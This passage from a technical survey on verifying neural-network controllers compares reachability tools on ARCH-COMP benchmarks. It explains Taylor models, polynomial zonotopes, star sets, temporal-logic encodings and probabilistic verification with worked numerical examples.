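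| TORA, reach | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 (5 s) | reach a target |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 (10 s) | reach a target |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advice given | 5 × 20, nine networks | 10 (10 s) | avoid another aircraft |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 20 (1 s) | keep the angle in a range from 0.5 s on |
| Double pendulum | 4 | – | 20 (1 s or 0.4 s) | stay in a box |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 20 (2 s) | stay in a box |
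| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 (3 s) | avoid a box |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 (5 s) | reach a height band and stay there |
| Docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 (40 s) | obey a speed limit that depends on distance |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 (6 s) | avoid an obstacle and be at the goal at 6 s |
| CartPole | 4 | – | 500 (10 s) | stay within 0.001 of the target from 8 s on |

TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating arm inside it. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons.

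The specifications use very little of signal temporal logic. Ten of the twelve benchmarks need only one "always" or "eventually" per task. Navigation combines an "always" with a goal at a fixed time, which is the target-avoid form from the previous section. Only the quadrotor naturally calls for nested operators, in the form "eventually always". No benchmark uses "until" or a deadline triggered by another event. The organisers distribute the requirements as plain text and say a standard format would help new tools enter.

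Even a plain "eventually" property can be hard to check. In simulations, the unicycle reaches the target only at the last moment, so JuliaReach tests its enclosure at exactly 10 seconds rather than over the whole last time step, which would give a larger box.

### Which tools returned a verdict

In the results below, ✓ means that the tool proved the requirement, ✗ that it found a violation, ? that it returned no verdict, and a dash that the report lists no result. Times are in seconds.

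| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 0.5 | ✓ 0.1 |
| TORA, remain | ✓ 9.0 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 66 | – |
| TORA, reach (tanh output) | ✓ 2.4 | ✓ 5.9 | ✓ 0.1 | ✓ 0.04 |
| TORA, reach (sigmoid) | ✓ 4.7 | ✓ 7.1 | ✓ 0.1 | ✓ 0.04 |
| Unicycle | ✓ 8.0 | ✓ 10.5 | ✓ 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | ✓ 4.1 | ✓ 0.6 | ✓ 4.1 | ✗ 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | ? 5.6 | ✓ 67 | ✓ 825 | – |
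| Double pendulum, more robust | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | ✗ 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | ✗ 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | ✓ 5.2 | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 7.2 | unclear, 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | ✓ 33 | ✓ 3,466 | ? 9.5 | – |
| Docking | ? 95 | – | ? 7.5 | – |
| Navigation, standard training | ✓ 412 | ✓ 135 | ? | – |
| Navigation, robust training | ✓ 2.3 | ✓ 22 | ✓ 7.6 | ✓ 33 |
| CartPole | smaller starting set only, 227 | ? 6.5 | – | – |

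The task that CROWN-Reach left undecided is listed as "Balancing", which is presumably CartPole. For attitude control, the report marks immrax's result as a violation in its table but describes the benchmark as verified in its text.

immrax, from the research group behind the interval methods of the previous section, solves a different problem from the others. It lets the network act continuously, without holding each output until the next reading. This explains the single pendulum, where immrax found a violation and the other tools found a proof. Under continuous control the pendulum really does enter the permitted range too late.

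VerticalCAS is missing from the table because the tools simplified it. A pilot who follows the system's advice may choose among several accelerations, and the requirement covers every choice. CORA and CROWN-Reach instead assumed the pilot always follows one fixed rule. Both found violations for three of the four starting climb rates when the pilot always chose the worst acceleration, and for two when the pilot always chose the middle one. JuliaReach tried only the middle acceleration and also found violations for two.

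The tools relied heavily on splitting the starting set for the harder tasks. CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took half a minute. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of the six uncertain variables. On the less robust double pendulum, CORA failed, while CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tools decide nearly the same set of tasks as in 2025. They have mainly become faster, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

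### One control step through a Taylor model

A Taylor model is a polynomial $p$ together with an error interval $I$. In a closed loop, $p$ is a function of the starting state $s$, so the model gives a separate enclosure, $p(s)+I$, for each starting state, whereas a box gives one enclosure for all of them.

To see what this gains, take the plant of the previous section, whose next state is $1.1x+0.1u$, and a one-neuron network, $u=-2\tanh x$. The starting state $s$ lies in $[-0.5,0.5]$. One control step goes as follows:

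1. The state is the polynomial $s$, with no error.
2. On this range, $\tanh s$ differs from $s-\tfrac13s^3$ by at most 0.0038. The control is therefore $-2s+\tfrac23s^3+[-0.0076,\,0.0076]$.
3. The plant combines the two: $1.1s+0.1u = 0.9s+0.067s^3+[-0.0008,\,0.0008]$.

In step 3, the control term $-0.2s$ cancels part of the state term $1.1s$ because both use the same variable $s$. The upper bound on the next state is then 0.459, compared with a true maximum of 0.458. If the state and control were in separate boxes, the bound would be 0.642, and the enclosure would grow even though the true set shrinks.

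If the network has several layers, the method repeats step 2 for each layer. If the plant is in continuous time, step 3 is a validated integration that treats time as an additional variable of the polynomial.

Verisig 2.0 and POLAR both work this way. Verisig 2.0 expands each activation function in a Taylor series, which requires derivatives, so it handles sigmoid and tanh but not ReLU. POLAR can also use Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which presents a faster successor to POLAR, shows that the Bernstein polynomial for ReLU never falls below ReLU and exceeds it most at zero. On $[-1,1]$, the second-order polynomial is $\tfrac14(x+1)^2$, which is 0.25 too high at zero. Lowering it by 0.125 gives a Taylor model with an error of ±0.125, compared with ±0.25 for the best band between parallel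 lines.

The same paper tests how much the polynomial helps by comparing POLAR-Express with a baseline that passes the control to the plant as an interval, computed by α,β-CROWN, the strong network verifier described earlier. On 30 tasks, the baseline proved no requirements, refuted two and left 28 undecided, while POLAR-Express proved 26 and refuted four. Tight bounds on the network did not make up for losing track of how the control depends on the state. The baseline was also slow, because large sets make the plant harder to integrate. On the cruise controller, it ran for half an hour without an answer, while POLAR-Express proved the requirement in under 3 seconds and Verisig 2.0 proved it in 33 minutes. POLAR-Express's developers ran the comparison, but they report tuning every tool's settings for each benchmark.

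### Shared factors in polynomial zonotopes

CORA stores its sets as polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products and powers of the adjustable factors:

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_i\Big(\prod_k\alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)g_i+\sum_j\beta_j h_j\ :\ \alpha_k,\beta_j\in[-1,1]\Big\}.$$

The exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers. Each $\alpha$ can appear in many terms, so several quantities can depend on the same $\alpha$. Each $\beta$ appears in only one term and mainly represents errors.

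Such a set can be curved. The parabola in Eijgenraam's example, which took thousands of small boxes to cover closely, is exactly the set of points $(\alpha,\alpha^2)$, so it needs only one factor here.

In the one-neuron loop, the starting state is $0.5\alpha$ and the control is $-\alpha+0.083\alpha^3+0.0076\beta$. Because the same $\alpha$ occurs in both, they cancel in the plant as they do in a Taylor model. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe how CORA takes a set through a network:

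1. Compute the set of inputs to each neuron and bound its range.
2. Fit a quadratic to the activation function on that range.
3. Apply the quadratic to the set, which introduces no error because the result is again a polynomial zonotope.
4. Bound the gap between the quadratic and the activation function, and add it as a box.

For a ReLU on $[-1,1]$, their formula gives the same parabola as POLAR's, $\tfrac14(x+1)^2$. The number of terms grows with every layer, so for deep networks they recommend occasionally replacing the set with a simpler one that contains it. This keeps the computation manageable but loses any dependence of the control on the state that was carried by the discarded terms.

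Wang and colleagues do not count CORA among the tools that track dependence on the starting state, because the factors of a polynomial zonotope need not be the starting state's own variables. The distinction seems to matter less in practice, since CORA often matched POLAR-Express in speed and tightness in their tests, though it also had errors, described below.

### Converting between two kinds of set

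JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and ordinary zonotopes for the network, and has to convert between them in every control period. Both conversions can lose information.

A zonotope is linear in its factors, so it cannot represent the nonlinear terms of a Taylor model. After one step, the state in the example is $0.45\alpha+0.0083\alpha^3$ plus a small error. The simplest conversion replaces $\alpha^3$ with a new factor $\gamma$, which turns the cubic term into $0.0083\gamma$. The total range stays the same, but $\gamma$ varies independently of $\alpha$, so this term can no longer cancel against terms in $\alpha$. The loss is tiny here but grows with the size of the set and the curvature of the dynamics.

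Converting the network's output back to a Taylor model is difficult because of the number of factors. The network analysis adds a factor for each neuron it cannot treat exactly, but a Taylor model is practical only with few variables, so the tool has to merge factors into a coarser set. If the state and control shared a factor that was merged, the plant's integration treats their uncertainties as separate.

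JuliaReach was still the fastest of the three sample-and-hold tools on cruise control and on TORA's reach tasks, where the sets stay small. On TORA's remain task, which runs for 20 seconds with a ReLU controller, the error was hard to contain, and JuliaReach split the starting set into 240 boxes, while CROWN-Reach needed only 12. CROWN-Reach bounds the network by linear functions of the state and substitutes them into the plant's Taylor model, which keeps the linear part of the control's dependence on the state.

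### How the error interval takes over

A Taylor model tracks how the control depends on the state in its polynomial but not in its error interval, which follows ordinary interval arithmetic, so the dependency problem remains at a smaller scale. Suppose the one-neuron loop enters its second step with an error of ±0.0008 in the state. The network passes about twice that error to the control. When the plant combines state and control, the polynomial part of the state is multiplied by $1.1-0.2=0.9$, but the error is multiplied by $1.1+0.2=1.3$.

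At that rate, the error from the first step alone grows to about ±0.14 after 20 more steps and about ±2 after 30, when the true states lie within about ±0.02. The polynomial is still accurate, but the interval around it is too wide for the enclosure to be useful.

The set also grows faster as it widens, because polynomials fit worse on wider ranges. The cubic approximation of tanh is off by at most 0.0038 on $[-0.5,0.5]$ and 0.095 on $[-1,1]$, 25 times as much for twice the width. The larger error widens the next set, which increases the error again, until the integration fails.

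When the input interval is too wide, adding terms to a Taylor series makes the approximation worse. The series for tanh around zero converges only for inputs smaller than $\pi/2\approx1.57$ in size, because tanh becomes infinite at the complex points $\pm i\pi/2$. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, replace Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which are fitted over a whole interval instead of around one point. For $1/(1+25x^2)$ on $[-1,1]$, the degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. In closed loops, they report that this change alone moves some requirements from undecided to proved. Their certificates cover a discrete-time version of the plant, so a proof for the continuous system would also need a bound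 on the discretisation error. For polynomial dynamics the choice makes no difference, because the dynamics don't need to be approximated.

Preconditioning, which Verisig 2.0 uses, is one of two older remedies that act on the error interval itself. It is related to Lohner's tilted rectangles. It splits the Taylor model into an inner map that carries the dependence on the starting state, followed by an outer map that changes coordinates. The solver chooses new coordinates as the set moves, so the error is bounded in a frame that follows the flow, which reduces wrapping.

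POLAR-Express uses symbolic remainders. At each layer of the network, it stores the old error interval beside the matrix that acts on it, instead of multiplying the two into a new box. At later layers, the tool multiplies only the matrix, and it applies the result to the interval once at the end. In the ten-layer network described earlier, ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic would enlarge an incoming error by a factor of 1,024. Symbolic remainders would enlarge it by a factor of 32, which is exact for that network. With symbolic remainders, the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

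This only delays the growth. The curved part of each activation function is still evaluated with intervals, which adds new error at every layer. POLAR-Express also converts the stored errors to a plain interval at the network's output, so the factor of 1.3 in the one-neuron loop would remain, because the two copies of the error are combined in the plant. If the dependence on the error were tracked through the plant as well, the factor would be 0.9 and the error would shrink toward zero. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) develops this idea with sets designed to preserve linear dependencies between the blocks of the loop over the long term.

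### A cart that needs the link

Wang and colleagues compared plain control intervals with symbolic sets on TORA's reach task, using the competition's starting box and target. With the sigmoid controller, the interval baseline ran for 218 seconds without reaching a verdict, while POLAR-Express, which uses symbolic sets, proved the requirement in half a second.

The equations suggest why:

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\quad \dot x_2=-x_1+0.1\sin x_3,\quad \dot x_3=x_4,\quad \dot x_4=u.$$

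The cart's position $x_1$ and speed $x_2$ must enter a target that is 0.3 wide in each. The control acts only on the arm's angle $x_3$, which pushes the cart through the small term $0.1\sin x_3$. The arm has no spring or friction, so only feedback limits its motion. When the verifier represents the control as a separate interval, it treats that feedback as a disturbance, and the enclosure of the angle widens at each step. If the verifier had no bound on the angle, the term could shift the cart's position by up to 0.33 in either direction after 5 seconds, which would make the enclosure more than twice as wide as the target.

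Interval methods can succeed if they capture some of the control's dependence on the state, as Jafarpour and colleagues did on this task with interaction bounds and extra variables. immrax now verifies the task in 0.04 seconds, under continuous control, using polytopes whose faces rotate with the flow.

### Two tasks that stay hard

CartPole has ordinary dynamics and only four state variables, but the network acts every 0.02 seconds. Verification must therefore follow 500 passes through it, ten times as many as in any other benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose. The target makes this looseness a bigger problem, because the cart's position starts anywhere within 0.1 of the centre and must end within 0.001 of it. The enclosure has to shrink a hundredfold, so the error interval must contract along with the true states rather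 than merely stay bounded.

CORA's proof starts from a box with 40% of the required width in each variable, which is 2.6% of the required volume. Dividing the full range of each variable into three gives 81 boxes, each smaller than the one CORA verified. If each took as long as CORA's run, the whole proof would take about five hours, but the outer boxes could well be harder to verify.

In the docking task, the spacecraft must keep its speed below $0.2+0.002054\,r$, where $r$ is its distance from the other craft. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear requirement for the lack of a proof, but the starting set seems at least as important. Both position coordinates can be as low as 70, which allows a speed of 0.403, and both velocity components can be 0.28, which gives a speed of 0.396. Some trajectories therefore begin with a margin of only 0.007, which a slight overestimation can use up.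 JuliaReach did prove the requirement for half the range of velocities, where the smallest starting margin is about 0.2. CORA's enclosure also diverged over the 40 seconds, although its simulations looked stable.

POLAR-Express had earlier verified a docking task over 120 control steps, but with both initial positions between 24 and 26 and the initial velocities known exactly.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

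Hamilton–Jacobi verification avoids propagating sets altogether. It starts from the unsafe states and works out which earlier states lead to them. Let $l(x)$ be the signed distance from state $x$ to the unsafe set, negative inside it. The method computes

$$V(x,t)=\text{the smallest value of } l \text{ that a path from } x \text{ meets between } t \text{ and the end, in the worst case.}$$

A state with $V>0$ is safe. $V$ equals $l$ at the end time, and the solver computes its earlier values by solving a partial differential equation backwards in time on a grid of states. At each grid point, the solver needs the worst-case direction in which the loop can push the state.

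*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this to networks that receive an inaccurate estimate of the state. At each grid point, α,β-CROWN bounds the network's output over all the estimates it could receive for that state, and the solver assumes the worst control within the bounds. The method still puts the control in an interval, but it preserves most of the control's dependence on the state because each interval is computed for a single state rather than a whole reachable set.

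In one test, a rover moves at 1 metre per second towards a round obstacle and can misjudge its position by 0.5 metres in each direction and its heading by 0.1 radians. Lin and colleagues measured the volume of states that their method could not certify as safe, and did the same for NNV, a toolbox built on star sets. NNV's volume was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. However, NNV converted its sets back into boxes at every step, so the test gives little evidence about methods that keep symbolic sets from step to step.

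The grid limits the method to small systems. With a hundred points per variable, it has a million points for the rover's three variables and $10^{24}$ for the quadrotor's twelve. The values on the grid are also approximate, and the published method does not appear to bound the error between grid points. Without such a bound, the result is weaker than a validated enclosure.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) verifies safety over an unbounded time horizon. The user proposes a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. If the program can show that no step leads out of the set, the system is always safe. To check this, the program splits the set into pieces, gets the range of controls for each piece from a network verifier, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the plant can leave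 the set from that piece under those controls.

Their toy example shows what happens when the checker loses the link between state and command. A counter runs from 0 to 3, and a network tells it to reset at 3 and to count up otherwise. If the checker knows only that both commands occur, it must allow for "count up" at 3, which leads to the unsafe value 4. Treating 3 as a separate piece rules out that command at 3. On real networks, the method took seconds for two layers of 1,024 neurons, while checking everything in one formula timed out after an hour for anything above two layers of 56. The method applies to discrete-time systems, and the user must find a suitable set.

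### Rounding errors and faulty software

A computer proof also depends on its arithmetic. The competition report does not discuss floating-point rounding, and a ✓ in its tables does not mean that the tool bounded the rounding error. JuliaReach comes closest to doing so, because it uses interval arithmetic for its plant analysis and validates its counterexamples with enclosures, but that does not by itself cover the network analysis and the conversions. The 2023 toolbox that preceded immrax left rounding to future work. Xie and Alanwar checked their sets against large numbers of simulated trajectories and found none that left the sets, which is good evidence against mistakes but not a guarantee.

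Rounding alone will rarely change a verdict. Even the docking benchmark's margin of 0.007 is far larger than the rounding errors in double precision, unless the control loop amplifies them as strongly as the Lorenz equations do. Verifiers on graphics processors often use single precision, with about seven digits, so their rounding errors are larger relative to the margin.

Programming errors have caused worse failures. When Wang and colleagues ran the then-current version of CORA on a 12-variable quadrotor, simulated trajectories left the computed sets, so the sets did not enclose all reachable states. On another benchmark, CORA's sets and simulations both disagreed with those of every other tool. The 2026 competition publishes its code and reruns every tool in a standard container on one server, which makes results repeatable but does not rule out bugs. Agreement between tools with separate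 code is better evidence, and three such tools proved the same result for the unicycle and for TORA's remain task.

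## Turning the loop and the specification into one network

The competition's tools first compute a reachable tube and then test the requirement on it. Even an exact tube can fail to settle whether a requirement holds when every trajectory meets it but at different times. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, combine the two stages in one network that takes the starting state as input and returns the robustness of the STL formula on the trajectory from that state. If the output is positive for every state in the starting set, the formula holds. Bounding a network's output over a set of inputs is a standard problem, so existing tools can be used for this check. Fainekos (2024), in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Feedback Controllers for Temporal Logic Tasks*, lists CROWN and POLAR among them.

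### Writing a formula with ReLUs

Once the predicates have values, robustness needs only min and max, and one ReLU is enough for either:

$$\min(a,b)=b-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad \max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, the first ReLU outputs the excess $b-a$, and subtracting it leaves $a$. Otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and $b$ remains. Hashemi and colleagues use an equivalent form with four ReLUs,

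$$\min(a,b)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big],$$

which fits a standard layered network because $b$ does not have to bypass the ReLUs.

An "always" over three steps takes two of these operations. If the predicate has the values $\mu_0,\mu_1,\mu_2$, then

$$m=\mu_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_1-\mu_0),\qquad \rho=\mu_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_2-m).$$

In the parking example, the car's clearance margins at seconds 2, 3 and 4 were 1, 0.5 and 1 metres. The first formula gives $m=0.5-0=0.5$ and the second gives $\rho=1-0.5=0.5$, the smallest of the three margins.

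This chain needs another layer for every additional step. Hashemi and colleagues instead compare the values in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, so six layers are enough for up to 64 values. The depth of the formula's network grows logarithmically with the horizon and linearly with the size of the formula. "Eventually" uses max instead of min, and "until" combines the two as in its definition. The predicates must be linear functions of the state. The formula determines all the weights, so this part of the network needs no training.

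This encoding loosens plain interval bounds. Suppose each of the three margins is uncertain by 0.3 metres. Taking the minimum of the intervals directly, as Baird and colleagues do, gives $[0.2,0.8]$ and proves the requirement. IBP applied to the two ReLU formulas gives $[-0.5,1.3]$, because $\mu_2$ now appears both inside and outside a ReLU and IBP treats the two occurrences as independent. For an "always" over $n$ values that all have the same interval, IBP's result is $n$ times as wide as it should be. The encoding is therefore useful only with methods that track dependence.

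### Stacking fifty copies of the controller

If the plant is also a ReLU network, the closed loop can be written as a single network, with one block per time step. Each block is a copy of the controller followed by a copy of the plant. A linear plant also works and adds no ReLUs. The formula is evaluated over the whole trajectory, so each block also passes on all the earlier states. This makes the layers wider from block to block, and Hashemi and colleagues call the result a trapezium network. For cruise control, with six state variables, the last block passes 306 numbers to the formula after 50 steps. The units that copy old states are linear, so they add no on-or-off cases.

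The depth multiplies because each pass through the controller takes as input the state that the previous pass produced. A controller with 3 hidden layers, run for 50 steps, contributes 150 hidden layers to the combined network. A plant network with 2 hidden layers would add another 100, while a single "always" over the whole horizon would add 6.

In the ten-layer example, IBP's overestimation doubled every two layers. At that rate it would reach $2^{75}$, or about $4\times10^{22}$, after 150 layers. The overestimation is smaller but still large in the simple loop with next state $1.1x+0.1u$ and control $u=-2x$. Starting from a radius of 1, the true radius after 50 steps is 0.005 and IBP's is about 500,000. Unrolling the loop neither causes nor reduces this error, because IBP does the same arithmetic on the unrolled network as a verifier that stores state and control in separate boxes at every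 step. Unrolling does help methods like CROWN, which can carry the coefficient of $x$ through all 50 steps and, in this linear example, find the true radius.

The number of ReLU cases grows just as fast. If 3 units are undecided in each pass, 50 passes have 150 undecided units and up to $2^{150}$ cases, about $10^{45}$. Most of these cases never occur when the starting set has only a few dimensions, but a longer horizon always adds more units to decide. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents the cases with on-or-off variables in a single set instead of listing them. The set's description grows in proportion to the total number of undecided ReLUs over all time steps, so the method lets the user cap the number of on-or-off variables. It relaxes the remaining ReLUs, which makes the set larger.

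Another compromise is to unroll only a few steps at a time and put a box around the result. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes this as often more tractable than handling the whole horizon at once, though errors carry over from one box to the next. After the rotating square makes ten turns of 45 degrees, the final box is 32 times too wide if a new box is drawn after every turn, and 2 times too wide if one is drawn only after every fifth turn. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applies partial unrolling to controllers that work from images. When its method unrolls $m$ steps at a time, it must also compute the sets for 1 to $m-1$ steps to cover the times in between.

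### Exact and approximate star sets

Star sets are a common choice for the unrolled network. A star set has the form

$$\{\,c+V\alpha\ :\ C\alpha\le d\,\}.$$

A star set resembles a zonotope, except that the factors $\alpha$ can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities instead of each lying between −1 and 1. Applying a weight matrix changes only $c$ and $V$. As in a zonotope, the factors keep their meaning from layer to layer.

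When a ReLU's input $z$ can have either sign, the exact analysis splits the star into two. One adds the inequality $z\ge0$ and outputs $z$, and the other adds $z\le0$ and outputs zero. After the last layer, a linear program finds the smallest output in each star. The smallest of these is the true minimum robustness over the starting set. If it is negative, the star that attains it contains starting states that violate the formula.

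Exact analysis of the unrolled network avoids the problem with the points moving along a line, which reach the region between 5 and 5.5 at different times. If the checker looks at positions every 0.4 seconds, interval robustness has a lower end of −0.3 even at the best single time, 4.8 seconds, so it cannot prove the formula. The unrolled network computes a separate robustness for each starting position. Its smallest output is 0.05, at starting positions 0.25 and 0.65, so the exact analysis proves the formula without the user having to split the starting set.

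In practice, an exact analysis produces far fewer stars than the worst case allows, but still many, even for one pass through a small network. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran an exact analysis of one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which has 300 ReLUs. It took 21 minutes and ended with 376,352 stars.

The approximate analysis keeps a single star. For each undecided unit with input range $[l,u]$, it adds a new variable $y$ for the output and three inequalities:

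$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These describe the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. Nothing branches, although the linear programs grow with every new variable.

The triangle gives a looser lower bound for min than for max. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently over $[0,1]$, their minimum is never below 0, but the triangle gives a lower bound of −0.5 (IBP gives −1). For max, an example is the requirement that the car be in the bay or not in the bay, which interval robustness leaves undecided when $b$ is in $[-1,1]$. Its robustness is $\max(b,-b)=-b+\mathrm{ReLU}(2b)$. The first two inequalities make this at least $-b$ and at least $b$, so the lower bound is 0, which is exact. The verifier can avoid the loose min for an outermost "always" by checking each step separately. The loss matters when an "always" is inside an "eventually", as in the parking requirement.

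*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) extends both analyses to more piecewise linear activation functions. The exact analysis does not apply to smooth functions such as tanh, because they cannot be divided into a finite number of linear pieces.

### Cruise control over 10 to 50 steps

Tran and colleagues timed the approach of Hashemi and colleagues on ARCH-COMP's adaptive cruise controller, which has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each. They compared it with their own method, ProbStarTL, which tests the formula directly on star sets instead of turning it into a network.

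| Steps | Hidden layers of the unrolled controller | Its ReLUs | Robustness interval | One network (s) | ProbStarTL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | [26.9, 48.2] | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | [26.9, 48.2] | 76 | 5.9 |
| 30 | 150 | 3,000 | [26.9, 48.2] | 137 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 250 | 5,000 | [24.1, 44.3] | 357 | 29 |

The requirement holds at every horizon. With a horizon five times as long, the single-network method took 26 times as long to run, which is close to quadratic growth and far below the exponential worst case. Probably few units change sign within the starting set, and the growing number of copied states would by itself make the running time rise faster than the horizon. The robustness is also far above zero, so this test does not show how the method performs when the margin is narrow.

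ProbStarTL was 8 to 15 times as fast as the single-network method. Its developers ran the comparison, but two of them, Hoxha and Fainekos, also worked on the single-network method. For a plain safe-distance requirement on essentially the same benchmark, the tube-based competition tools needed 0.5 to 3.2 seconds for 50 steps, on different hardware. Encoding the formula therefore seems worth the extra computing time mainly for requirements that cannot be decided from a tube.

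### Sampling with a Lipschitz constant

For other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues propose a method called Lip-Verify. Let $R(s)$ be the robustness of the trajectory that starts at $s$, and suppose that $L$ limits how fast it changes:

$$|R(s)-R(s')|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The method simulates the loop from a grid of starting states, spaced so that every state in the starting set is within distance $r$ of a grid point. If the robustness at every grid point is greater than $Lr$, it is positive throughout the starting set, so the formula holds for the whole set.

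The formula itself adds little to $L$. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that the robustness of an STL formula is Lipschitz continuous if its predicates are, since min and max keep the larger of two constants. A formula with hundreds of comparisons can therefore have the same constant as its steepest predicate.

The loop is the harder part. The simplest bound on $L$ multiplies the constants of the separate components, which discards signs just as IBP does. In the loop with $u=-2x$, it gives a factor of 1.3 per step instead of 0.9, so the bound after 50 steps is again about 500,000. If the smallest robustness on the grid is 0.1 and the starting interval is $[-1,1]$, a constant of 1 requires about 10 samples and a constant of 500,000 requires about 5 million. With $n$ uncertain variables, these sample counts are raised to the power $n$.

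Hashemi and colleagues compute a Lipschitz constant for the whole chain from starting state to robustness, and how practical the method is depends on how tight that constant is. They call the method, Lip-Verify, sound and complete. The completeness claim makes sense as long as the smallest robustness is not exactly zero, because a fine enough grid then either passes the test or contains a violation. If it is exactly zero, no grid is fine enough. Zhang, Ruan and Xu take a similar approach in DeepNNC. They unroll the closed loop to prove that it is Lipschitz continuous, then verify it with an optimisation method that relies on this property.

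### From star sets to probabilities

A yes-or-no verdict is the same for a controller that fails from one starting state in a million and for one that fails from half of them. StarV, a Python toolbox by Tran and colleagues, can return a probability instead. It uses ProbStars, which are star sets whose factors $\alpha$ follow a normal distribution truncated to the region where $C\alpha\le d$. Because $\alpha$ refers to the same factors throughout the network and the plant, the probability of any later event is the probability that $\alpha$ lies in a corresponding region.

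Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, gives the semantics of ProbStarTL, a discrete-time logic with "always" and "eventually" over bounded windows. StarV rewrites "until" in terms of these two operators. On a given sequence of ProbStars, StarV turns the formula into an "or" of "and" statements. Each "and" adds linear inequalities on $\alpha$, so it describes another ProbStar $S_i$. The formula holds on the union of the $S_i$, and inclusion–exclusion gives the probability of this union from the probabilities of the $S_i$ and their overlaps.

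The moving points again make a small case. Let the starting position have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, cut off at 0 and 1. A point is in the region at 4.4 seconds if it started in $[0.6,1]$, at 4.8 seconds if it started in $[0.2,0.7]$, and at 5.2 seconds if it started in $[0,0.3]$. Only neighbouring ranges overlap, so the probability is

$$0.3023+0.7745+0.1524-0.1499-0.0918\approx0.9876.$$

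This is also the probability that the normal variable lies between 0 and 1, so every permitted starting position satisfies the formula. The remaining 1.2% is the part of the distribution outside the starting set.

The same reading explains the cruise-control results. ProbStarTL gave a satisfaction probability of 0.9512 at all four horizons, although the other method proved that the requirement always holds. The probability that four independent normal variables all fall within 2.5 standard deviations of their means is also 0.9512, so ProbStarTL's result is almost certainly the probability of the starting set itself, which would mean the two methods agree.

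With $n$ sets, inclusion–exclusion can have $2^n-1$ terms, so StarV also offers an approximate check that computes only a lower and an upper bound. The largest probability of any single set is always a lower bound, and in the small example it is 0.77.

Tran also reports a case in which the probability is not trivial. The formula describes a failure of the cruise controller:

$$F_{[0,T]}\,G_{[0,5]}\,\big(x_{\text{lead}}-x_{\text{ego}}\le 10+1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}\big).$$

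The event is that, at some time up to step $T$, the gap to the car ahead falls to or below the safe distance and stays there for the next five steps. Its probability was about $3.4\times10^{-9}$ for $T=10$, 0.019 for $T=20$ and between 0.0121 and 0.0125 for $T=30$. The last two results conflict if the starting distribution was the same, because a longer window for "eventually" cannot make the event less likely.

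### The cost of an exact probability

The calculation is slow even for a single pass through a network with no loop. StarV took about 24 hours on 16 cores for 90 such queries on the collision-avoidance networks. Most of that time is spent on stars with almost no probability, so the tool can discard every intermediate star whose probability is below a threshold and account for the discarded probability in the upper bound.

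For the network with 376,352 stars, a threshold of $10^{-5}$ left 4,874 stars and cut the time from 21 minutes to under 4. But the upper bound on the probability of a violation rose almost 6,000-fold, from $9.1\times10^{-6}$ to 0.054. Each discarded star is negligible, but there must have been thousands of them, and the bound has to include them all as possible violations. A user who only wants to know whether a violation exists can use nnenum, a verifier that stops at the first counterexample, which took 1.6 seconds.

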